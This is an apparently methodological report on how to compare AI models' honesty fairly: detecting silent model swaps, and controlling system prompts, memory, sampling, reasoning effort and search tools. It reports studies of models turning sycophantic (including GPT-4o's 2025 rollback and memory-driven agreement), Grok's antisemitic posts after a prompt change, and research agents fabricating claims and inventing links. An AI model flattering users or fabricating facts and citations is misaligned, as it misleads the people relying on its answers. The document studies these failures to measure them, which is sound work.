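A tester can check whether a model has changed by comparing two batches of its answers. The distance between the batches is the average number of matching positions for two answers within the first batch, plus the same average for the second batch, minus twice the average for answers from different batches. Suppose that two answers from the same batch match at 30 of 50 positions on average. If answers from different batches also match at 30, the distance is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If they match at only 24, it is 12. Even an unchanged model rarely gives a distance of exactly zero, because its answers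 vary. The tester therefore shuffles the answers between the two batches many times and recomputes the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the tester reports a change. With this threshold, an unchanged model causes a false alarm about one time in twenty.

Someone who runs the test weekly with a 5% false-positive rate should expect two or three false alarms a year from a model that never changes, and has about a 93% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold or a repeat test after each alarm reduces the number of false alarms.

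In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, the test found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models did not match the weights Meta had released.

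In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the test much weaker against a provider that secretly mixes altered outputs with genuine ones. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, its false-alarm rate. They also found sizeable distances between instances of the same model, and warn that differences in serving software can produce false results.

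### Two alternatives and their blind spots

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) addresses both problems. Its method scores how surprising each returned answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It then fits one temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to the whole batch, which absorbs most of the effect of legitimate differences in settings. It counts the answers that remain highly unusual and compares the count with a threshold set using 16 to 19 legitimate ways of serving the model. On 26 endpoints serving the claimed model, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 test settings.

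The scoring requires the claimed model's weights, so the method cannot be used on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude. It was also worst at detecting the substitution that matters most for version checks, an earlier release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's platform, replaced Qwen3.8-27B on long replies, the method's power never exceeded 0.07, even when the older model supplied a quarter of the answers. Mei and colleagues did not report results for complete replacement, which might be easier to detect.

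*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check, without access to a model's weights, whether the model has changed. The tester asks the model for obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and keeps the questions that it answers consistently. A consistent wrong answer is as useful as a right one, because the aim is to recognise the model. Later the tester asks the same questions, counts the changed answers, and uses a statistical test to check whether there are more than the model's own inconsistency would explain.

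In tests on 16 commercial models, this method detected all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 controls. It missed 13 of 85 swaps to a model in a higher price tier, because a stronger model has much of the same factual knowledge. It also accepted all nine quantized versions that Fang and colleagues tried. They deliberately allowed for quantization to avoid accusing honest resellers, but this is a drawback for a tester who suspects that quantization has changed a hallucination rate.

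The fingerprint could also miss changes in sycophancy, because a developer could presumably train a model to agree with users more often without altering its recall of boiling points. Model Equality Testing would be more likely to detect such a change, at least if the prompts included conversations in which a user objects.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Earlier outputs, or the released weights | Slight loss of precision; occasional substitution |
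| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights | An earlier release of the same model; 4-bit weights on short replies |
| Knowledge-boundary fingerprints | Earlier answers to obscure factual questions | Quantization; some upgrades; probably, changes that leave factual recall alone |

All three methods test whether a system has changed, but not whether it has become less honest. Model Equality Testing could detect a change if a model started putting its answers in bullet points, even if the facts in them stayed the same. After detecting a change, the tester still has to rerun the honesty questions.

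### A date without a cause

Repeated tests can place a change between the last matching batch and the first that differs. Fang and colleagues retested their 16 models from March 2026 onwards, and all were stable through the seventh week. In the ninth, one large Qwen model's answers differed from its original ones 7.8% of the time, up from 1.7%, and the shift also appeared on the official API. By September, the rate for GLM-5 had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. New weights, a new system prompt or a change in serving could each explain such a jump, and the test does not distinguish between them.

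Training news announced around the time a model's behavior changed sometimes identifies the cause, but timing alone can't distinguish a training update from a changed system prompt. When GPT-4o became more sycophantic in April 2025, the cause was a training update, which OpenAI rolled back within four days while the model's name stayed the same. Outsiders know this because OpenAI disclosed it.

An earlier dispute shows that even the nature of a change can be hard to determine. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved markedly. Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

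The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study's first version tested only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. They also pointed out that some of the apparent decline in coding came from extra formatting around the code, which stopped it from running as submitted. Their argument fits the June score well, since a model that gave the same answer to every question would score about 51% if the numbers were evenly split between primes and composites. It fits the March score less well, because 84% is too high for a fixed answer. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which would be a change in behaviour more than in knowledge. Neither side could inspect the training, and the finding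 that has held up best is that the service had changed.

### A protocol for comparing two models

Testers can't remove all of this uncertainty, but four precautions make them much less likely to mistake a version change for a difference between models.

1. **Pin the snapshot.** Use a dated version and call it through the developer's own API. Resellers are riskier: 7 of the 28 reseller endpoints that Fang and colleagues checked did not match the model they advertised. If the comparison concerns a chatbot, which users generally can't pin, the result applies to that product on those dates and not to a particular set of weights. With an open model, the tester can download the weights and avoid most of the problem.

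2. **Log what comes back.** Save each response with its time, the settings requested, the model identifier returned and any fingerprint. The identifier is only the provider's word, but a change in it partway through a run is a clear warning. It also helps to save the changelog and the alias documentation, since companies can edit both later.

3. **Interleave the models.** Send each question to both models within a few minutes, in random order, instead of testing one model this week and the other next week. If one service changes halfway through, the gap between the models will shift at that point, and the log will show when. With separate weeks, the same change would look like a stable difference between the two models.

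4. **Repeat a reference set.** Before the main test, put a fixed set of questions to each model twice. Kaplan calls this a null test: the model has not changed, so any difference between the two runs is noise. Chen and colleagues found that the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another, so a later disagreement of 6% might signal a change in the first case and would be unremarkable in the second. Put the same questions to both models again at the end. The set should include obscure facts, which help to identify the model, and some of the honesty questions, which show whether the behaviour under study has moved. If the final answers differ by more than the noise, analyse the results from before and after the change separately, or run the comparison again.

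## Controlling system prompts, sampling settings and reasoning effort

Even with pinned snapshots, two models can receive different instructions, sampling settings and amounts of reasoning time. These are all part of the deployment stack, and some can change an honesty score by more than the usual gap between rival models.

A single sentence in the prompt can greatly change how often a model answers wrongly. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 reasoning models on short factual questions, without search, in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025). Their standard prompt asked for an answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise for "I don't know". With that prompt, the small open model Qwen3-8B, in its thinking mode, was wrong on 30% of SimpleQA questions. Without the request to abstain, it was wrong on more than 90%.

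When given the same invitation to abstain, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped it for those two models. This was reasonable because they mainly wanted to compare each model with itself at different levels of reasoning, but it makes their figures unsuitable for ranking models. At low effort, GPT-5 was wrong on 15% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-5 mini on 41%, but only GPT-5 was invited to abstain, so an unknown part of that 26-point gap comes from the prompt.

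### What published system prompts ask for

Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts that include instructions relevant to honesty. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs Claude to push back where needed, say when it isn't sure that something it recalls is true, and own its mistakes without "surrender". It also instructs Claude not to give a dose of a children's medicine from memory if it can't find the label. The prompt calls for short replies with brief caveats, which may leave less room for expressing doubt.

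Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found that Anthropic had added the request for brevity to the newer one. Someone who saw fewer caveats from Fable 5.1 in the app could therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the new weights.

The published text is also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of each current prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions it uses in other chats. Willison points out that the published text also omits the tool descriptions. When he questioned Fable 5.1, it described further blocks of instructions for memory, past chats and citations, though a model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence.

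xAI's prompts have been less cautious. In July 2025, as PolitiFact recounts, the company instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Antisemitic posts from Grok followed. xAI blamed its system prompt, but Willison found that one of the sentences it blamed did not appear in its published prompt history. Outsiders who relied on that history would have missed a suspected cause.

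Days later xAI edited the prompt again because Grok 4 had been consulting Elon Musk's views before answering. The Decoder (2025) reports that the company also promised to fix the underlying model. A prompt can thus suppress a behaviour that the weights would otherwise produce. OpenAI also tried a prompt change on the sycophantic GPT-4o before rolling back the model.

### Swapping the prompts

A tester can separate the prompt from the weights by running each model under both prompts. The sycophancy rates below are invented.

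| | Under A's prompt | Under B's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18% | 11% |
| Model B | 16% | 10% |

Each product uses its own prompt, so customers see 18% from A and 10% from B, a gap of 8 points. With the prompt held fixed, the gap is 2 points under A's prompt and 1 point under B's. Switching model A to B's prompt lowers its rate by 7 points, while switching model B to A's prompt raises B's by 6. These two effects differ by a point because model and prompt interact slightly.

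Most of the 8-point difference disappears when the prompt changes, so it would be a mistake to credit all of it to preference optimization. The remaining 2 points might be noise, because with 500 separate questions per model, the standard error of that gap is about 2.4 points.

Real system prompts need some editing before testers swap them between models. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 names the model, lists Anthropic's products and gives the end of May 2026 as its knowledge cutoff. Another company's model might make new mistakes if it were told that this cutoff was its own. The tester should replace such details with correct ones for each model, keep the instructions about behaviour, and publish the edited text.

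The wording of the user's message needs the same control. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models eight versions of each situation, changing only social cues such as confidence or distress. Emotional pressure and requests for validation often raised sycophancy, while an explicit request for independent judgment tended to lower it. Their sensitivity score is the share of version pairs with different labels. If one of the eight versions gets a different label from the rest, 7 of the 28 pairs differ and the score is 0.25. Some models were sycophantic under nearly every version, so they scored low on sensitivity. Others were less sycophantic under the neutral version but changed more with the cues.

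### Why a blank prompt is not neutral

An empty system prompt may not be a neutral alternative to A's prompt or B's. If a developer trained its model with its usual prompt in place, the model may rely on instructions that the empty prompt removes.

Two developers could train their models to admit ignorance in different ways. One trains on conversations with no system prompt, so its model abstains by default. The other puts "say when you are unsure" at the top of its training conversations and keeps that line in its app. Users of the two apps might see equally honest answers, but a test with blank system prompts would make the second model look much less honest, because the effect of its training depends on the prompt.

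A blank system prompt is a realistic test condition for some customers. Anthropic does not apply its app prompts to the API, so a programmer who supplies no system prompt uses Claude without one. Testing with a blank prompt measures the behavior that programmer sees, which may differ from what an app user sees. Testing each model with its own prompt, the other models' prompts, a short shared prompt and no prompt shows how much the ranking depends on the prompt. Usually only the developer knows which prompts it used in training.

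### User memory

A chatbot with memory stores notes about a user and gives them to the model in later conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) cites prompts that users have extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as evidence that these products generally load the notes at the start of each conversation, so memory acts like a system prompt that differs for every user.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without context from those conversations, and used a model judge to identify overly agreeable replies. Profiles drawn from the conversations raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

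Llama 4 Scout also showed no significant change with a profile, but its agreement rose by 25% with the full conversations. It rose by 15% even with synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the effect seems to come from having any long context. All the real conversations were with GPT-4.1 Mini, so the other models were given replies they had not generated. Conversation histories from their own products might affect them differently.

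*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems with plain chat history, using synthetic conversations in which users expressed misconceptions. Across three memory systems and five models, memory increased sycophancy more than history did, and the step that extracts notes for memory contributed substantially. *OP-Bench* (2026) also found more deferential wording with memory turned on. But its template for the memory condition included an instruction to act as the user's friend, which could explain some of the change if the other condition lacked it.

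A tester can find out which parts of the context matter by varying them separately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) does this with invented users. It varies whether the profile matches the user and, independently, whether the earlier conversation was personal or analytical.

Account type can introduce the same confound by accident. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise. Two testers with different subscriptions could get different sycophancy rates from the same model. They can avoid this by turning memory off or using the same written profile.

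### Temperature and truncation

At temperature T, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Truncation removes unlikely options before sampling. Top-p truncation, for example, keeps the most probable options until their combined probability reaches p.

The invented example below treats three complete answers to one question as if the model chose between them in a single step.

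| Setting | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 53% | 42% | 6% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When a model is slightly more likely to give a wrong answer than to say "I don't know", lowering the temperature makes it wrong every time, but the same change removes every error if "I don't know" is slightly more likely. The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many questions of each kind it contains, so a low temperature isn't a safer setting for honesty in general.

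Requesting the same temperature from two services doesn't guarantee that both use it. *API-TAIL* set aside ten endpoints that ignored the requested temperature, added their own system prompt or served heavily compressed weights. One model developer's own endpoint also appeared to apply a presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. Hosts usually don't document these choices.

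### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Identical requests often produce different replies even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable next token. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines, which identifies varying server load as the main cause.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with demand. Different batch sizes can change the order in which the software adds numbers, and this affects the result because computers round after each addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

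*The Unseen Variable* reports the company's demonstration with a large Qwen3 model, in which a thousand runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. All thousand were identical when the software performed the calculation the same way at every batch size. Many of the 80 may have differed only in wording, so honesty scores probably vary less than the texts do. But an outsider can't control the batch size on a commercial API, or tell from one run which answers are close to a tie.

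### How many repeated samples to take

Suppose that a tester compares two settings on the same n questions, with k answers per question at each setting. Let v be the variance between questions in the true effect of the setting, and w the variance from random sampling, added over the two settings. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the average gap is

√((v + w/k)/n).

Repeated answers reduce only w/k. With 500 questions, v = 0.01 and w = 0.08, one answer per question gives a standard error of 1.3 points. Five answers reduce it to 0.7 and twenty to 0.5, but no number of repeats can bring it below 0.45. About five answers per question would be a sensible start. Beyond that, adding questions helps more than adding repeats.

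A claim about one particular question needs many more answers. If a model gives way half the time, 20 samples leave a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 96 samples.

Testers should average the scores of repeated answers instead of grading the most common answer, because voting creates a different system from the one a user gets with a single request. Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote over 15 answers cut GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate by 8 points, mostly because the vote produced more abstentions.

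### Reasoning effort

Many models can reason before answering, and a setting controls how long they do so. Zhao and colleagues switched reasoning off and on in six models. The table gives the percentages of SimpleQA questions each model got wrong and right. In most cases, "on" means a low level of reasoning.

| Model | Wrong, off | Wrong, on | Right, off | Right, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 20.1 | 41.4 |
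| GPT-5 mini | 82.4 | 40.6 | 15.0 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1 | 48.1 | 12.6 | 22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.5 | 46.3 | 23.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 30.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6 | 33.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-lowest error rate with reasoning off and the highest with it on. Qwen3-8B's errors fell by 47 points although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so the whole improvement came from abstaining more often. Claude Sonnet 4's rise is harder to interpret, because the researchers also told the model to use its full thinking budget when reasoning was on.

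More reasoning after that often increased errors. From low to high effort, GPT-5's error rate rose by 9 points, roughly back to its rate with almost no reasoning. The increase was over 15 points for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions that it had declined at low effort. In one reasoning trace, it went from suggesting a date to being fairly sure of it, inventing support along the way. Grok-3 mini's error rate instead fell by 4.4 points, and over 90% of the questions it stopped getting wrong became abstentions.

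Zhao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why longer reasoning adds few right answers on such questions. If a fact is arbitrary and the weights contain no information about it, text generated from those weights can't supply it. Reasoning can still help a model combine facts it has. On FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions often take several steps, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 15% to 65% with reasoning on.

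These models are from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The design is still the right one for measuring the effect of the setting, because it holds the weights fixed. But that also makes it an inference contrast, which provides no direct evidence about the effect of reasoning training. Measuring that effect takes an ablation. If reasoning training raised a model's hallucination rate from 20% to 30% in both modes, switching reasoning on and off would show no difference.

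*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 58 sources and finds none that established, under matched conditions, that one specified change improved reasoning while reducing factual reliability. The paper treats whether such a trade-off exists as unresolved, since the lack of a demonstration isn't evidence against it.

### Length of the answer

A longer reply contains more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is about 18% in a reply with 10 claims and 55% in a reply with 40. Anthropic's request for brevity could therefore lower the share of replies with a hallucination without making any single claim more reliable.

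Yu and colleagues warn against directly comparing hallucination rates from long and short answers. Testers can request the same format from both models and report errors per claim alongside errors per reply. They should also count the useful claims, since a model can lower both rates by saying very little.

A cap on reasoning length can also affect whether a model gives an answer. With a budget of 256 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes ran out before finishing its reasoning and answered "I don't know". In one such case, doubling the budget let it finish and give a confident wrong answer.

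### The consumer app and the API

Claude's app adds a system prompt and may add memory, a writing style and the user's saved preferences. Anthropic can also append reminders to a user's message in a long conversation. It sends some queries for Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5 for safety reasons, so an answer that seems to come from Fable 5 may come from Opus 5. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

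Direct comparisons of a model's honesty in an app and through the API are rare. Anthropic reports that the instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests relative to the API with no system prompt. This makes an effect on honesty plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

Claims about a model's weights are better tested through the API than through the app, because the tester can control more of the setup. However, API results may not carry over to the app.

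### What to report, and signs that a setting explains the gap

A report that compares two models should state:

- the snapshot, the service and the dates of testing;
- the full system prompt and user template, including any edits for individual models;
- whether memory, personalization, search and other tools were on;
- temperature, truncation and penalties, with a note where the service's defaults applied;
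- the reasoning level, the number of reasoning tokens used, and any limit on output;
- the number of questions and of answers per question, with rates of right, wrong and declined answers.

Describing a model's settings as "default" is not enough, because defaults differ between companies and can change. Certain patterns in the results suggest that a setting accounts for some or all of the honesty gap between models.

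| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The gap shrinks when both models have the same prompt | System prompt | Complete the four-way swap |
| One model's extra errors fall on questions that the other declined | Abstention instruction or reasoning effort | Give both the same instruction at several effort levels |
| The ranking changes with reasoning effort | Reasoning effort | Compare the models over their full range of settings |
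| The gap appears on some accounts only | Memory or saved preferences | Repeat with both turned off |
| The gap appears in the app but not the API | Prompt, memory, routing or tools | Add the app's known features to the API one at a time |
| Errors differ per reply but not per claim | Length of the answer | Request the same format from both |
| The gap begins when a company edits its prompt | System prompt | Run the old and new prompts on the same snapshot |

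## Separating the model from its search engine and tools

Many assistants search the web before they answer, so the search engine is part of the deployment stack, like the system prompt. Search is harder to hold constant because the model writes the queries and the results affect what it writes next. Even with the same search engine, two models will usually read different pages.

### From a question to a cited report

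Suppose a user asks a deep research product which European cities cut bus fares after 2020 and what happened to passenger numbers. The product works in roughly five steps, any of which can introduce a falsehood.

1. Planning: the model divides the question into smaller tasks. If it drops "after 2020", the later steps may report accurately on the wrong cities.
2. Search: the model writes queries, and the search engine returns a ranked list of pages. If the list lacks the only page with passenger numbers, the model may supply a number from memory.
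3. Reading: the software passes some of the pages to the model, often only in part. A correction at the bottom of a long page may never reach it.
4. Synthesis: the model turns its notes into a report, and may attach one city's passenger numbers to another city's fare cut.
5. Citation: the model adds links. A link may lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence, or to no page at all.

A wrong passenger number in the final report looks the same whether the search engine, the page reader or the model introduced it. Whether the error can be attributed to training depends on which one did, because a developer can replace the search engine or the page reader without retraining the model.

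### The step at which errors arise

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), Zhan, Fan and colleagues looked for errors in the whole research process, not only in the final report. They collected the plans, searches and intermediate notes that five commercial products display in the browser, and also included an open-source system from Salesforce. An automated checker then compared each claim with the pages the product had retrieved. A claim that none of those pages supports counts as fabricated. If the cited page doesn't support the claim but another retrieved page does, the claim counts as misattributed.

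The last two columns below come from 25 questions with an answer and 25 that the researchers altered so that no answer existed. Each product had two attempts and needed to succeed only once.

| Product | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 12% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 28% | 28% |
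| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 24% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0% | 80% |

The two kinds of bad claim add up to 22% for both Gemini and OpenAI, whereas in Rao and colleagues' count, Google's product invented nearly four times as large a share of its links as OpenAI's did. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different versions and questions. But this table shows little difference in honesty that needs explaining, except that Google's product rejected none of the unanswerable questions.

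The records for three systems were detailed enough to trace chains of related errors. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the process, while Salesforce's system had over 40% of its errors in the last third. When a product got a short-answer question wrong, the earliest decisive error was most often a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary. A tester who read only the final reports would have attributed many of these errors to the writing stage.

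The tracing may overstate the influence of early errors, because Zhan and colleagues link two false claims when the first implies the second. If a model would have produced the same false claim at any point and happened to write it three times, the method would treat the first as the source of the other two.

The rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that had made two other agents hallucinate. The records also contain only what each company displays, so a claim taken from a page that the product opened but didn't show would count as fabricated. The checker was right on 95.2% of claims in one standard fact-checking set and 87.3% in a set of scientific claims, so a gap of three or four points between products is weak evidence of a real difference.

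The researchers also ran a small test on 20 questions, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 inside Salesforce's system and keeping everything else fixed. The share of propagated errors that occurred late barely changed (43.4% and 42.7%), and neither did the tendency to rely on early search results. They conclude that these patterns come more from the workflow than from the model. That may be right, but attributing differences in honesty would require knowing how many claims each model fabricated, which they don't report.

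Researchers can locate errors more directly when they have access to a system's internal messages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies systems in which separate models, each with its own instructions, act as a planner, several researchers and a writer. Annotators compare each sentence of the writer's report with the plan, the research notes and a list of links the system has verified. The plan usually contains no citations, so a false claim that begins there can reach the writer without a source. Outsiders rarely see such messages in a commercial product.

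### Invented links and dead links

Rao and colleagues counted links from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The rate of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research. They report a total of 53,090 links for this part of the study, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, and they don't explain the difference.

As before, a broken link counts as invented if the Wayback Machine has no copy of it. The other broken links once led to real pages that have since disappeared. The counts exclude links where the site apparently blocked the researchers' software.

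| System | Broken links | Invented | Dead but once real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

A link to a page that has since disappeared is fairly good evidence that the system really searched, because a search index can still list such a page. Most of the broken links from OpenAI's deep research product were of this kind, but none of the roughly 109 broken links from OpenAI's four single-search systems led to a page that had been archived. Rao and colleagues consider this consistent with the model writing links without basing them on search results, though they can't confirm it. A processing fault could also produce the zero. For example, if a product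 added tracking text to its links, the archive might hold the page only under the plain address.

The archive is incomplete, so the method will classify some real pages as invented, such as a small organisation's report that was taken down before it was archived. The opposite error occurs when an invented address happens to match an archived page. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but much of their supporting evidence concerns how many links are broken, not how many of the broken links are invented and how many are dead.

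Gaps in the archive probably can't explain the difference between the two deep research products. For Google's rate of invented links to be as low as OpenAI's 3.5%, 15.0% of Google's links would have to be real pages that had died. The archive held dead pages for only 5.2% of Google's links, so it would have to have missed about two-thirds of Google's dead pages and none of OpenAI's. Google's product cited 113 links per question and OpenAI's cited 41, so Google's may well have reached more obscure pages, but such a large difference in archive coverage seems unlikely.

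A second part of the study checked 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which answered questions written by experts in 32 fields. The broken-link rates were 9.4%, 4.2% and 8.5%, respectively. The researchers took the links from the search records in each company's API response, not from the text of the answers, so the figures reflect the three search services at least as much as the three models. The order of Claude and GPT-5.1 also depends on how Reddit is counted. Reddit supplied 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links and limits rapid automated checks, so Rao and colleagues counted all its pages as working. Without Reddit, GPT-5.1's rate rises to 10.4%, above Claude's.

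They then gave the three models a tool that checks whether a link works, and tested them on 435 of the same questions. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. Claude went from the lowest rate of the three to the highest without any retraining of the models. The smaller GPT-5 nano ended at 7.5% with the same tool, because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. A working link can still fail to support the claim beside it, and the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the final links.

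### Two explanations with the same output

Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's product may invent links because it combines address patterns from several pages while writing. They also suggest that OpenAI's rate may be lower because its product cites only pages it has visited. This second explanation is a little easier to test, because if a product displays the pages it opens, a tester can check whether every cited link is among them. If OpenAI's product strictly followed this rule, it would invent no links, so the remaining 3.5% would have to be real pages missing from the archive or addresses that the model miscopied.

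Even a perfect match would not identify the cause. OpenAI could have trained the model to cite only pages it has opened, or it could have added software that deletes any other link after the model has finished writing. The first would be a training choice and the second would be part of the deployment stack, but users would receive the same report either way. Telling them apart requires the model's raw output or the developer's account of the product.

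### Holding the documents fixed

Outsiders can give different models the same search engine. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the *BrowseComp-Plus* benchmark for this purpose. It has 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Human annotators checked that the collection contains the evidence for every answer, and the researchers added documents that look relevant but don't help.

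A tester can keep the documents fixed and change the retriever, the part of a search engine that selects and ranks documents. The main comparison used two retrievers, BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25, a long-established method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B turns the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can match a document that uses different words. Every model in the table below had the same instructions and received the first 512 tokens of the top five results from each search.

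| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 |

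Changing only the retriever more than doubled the accuracy of both Claude models. If one company sold GPT-5 with BM25 and another sold Claude Sonnet 4 with the better retriever, customers would see an accuracy gap of 19 points. The gap is 42 points when both models use BM25 and 33 when both use the better retriever, so the different search tools would hide much of the difference between the models.

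The last column also shows an interaction between model and retriever. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.7 points with BM25 but trailed it by 8.1 with the other retriever. Both differences exceed the 95% margins for 830 questions, which are about 3.6 and 4.5 points if the samples are treated as independent. A model that is already right on most questions has less room to improve, which can partly explain unequal gains but not a change in order. Which of these models is better at research therefore depends on the search tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched least often of the eight models, which may have limited how much it gained from better search results.

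Chen and colleagues also removed search by giving models all the evidence documents at once. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and the open model Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. The gap between them was about 10 points, down from 25 with the better retriever. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the models searched rather than how well they understood what they found.

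### Newer crossed comparisons

The models in that table date from 2025, but later studies have used the same questions. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports a substantial gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on BrowseComp-Plus when both use the same set-up. In the cases where GPT-5.5 did better, it tended to drop a weak guess and return to the original clues, while Opus 4.7 often kept searching for support for the same guess. The paper also finds that BM25 can return most of the needed documents if researchers configure it well and let the model look further down the results, so the poor BM25 scores of 2025 were partly due to one configuration. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) has agents search the same documents with terminal commands instead of a retriever.

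In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with each of eight retrieval methods. The best method beat BM25 by 31 or 32 points for every model, while the three models were never more than 4 points apart under any one method. The models' ranking changed from method to method, but most of those gaps are too small to distinguish from noise. With the same documents and the same BM25 retriever, gpt-oss-120b scored 36.0%, up from 28.7% in the earlier study, when the researchers reran it with a newer version of the software that serves the model.

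A model can fail even when it has the documents it needs. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) tests assistants that have to find information in a body of documents during a conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 18% to 25% of attempts across four search methods, and on only 40% when it received the right documents directly. Better search could therefore close only part of the gap to a perfect score on these tasks.

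### Accuracy is not honesty

Most crossed experiments report only accuracy, so they don't show whether a model that failed to find an answer admitted it or invented one.

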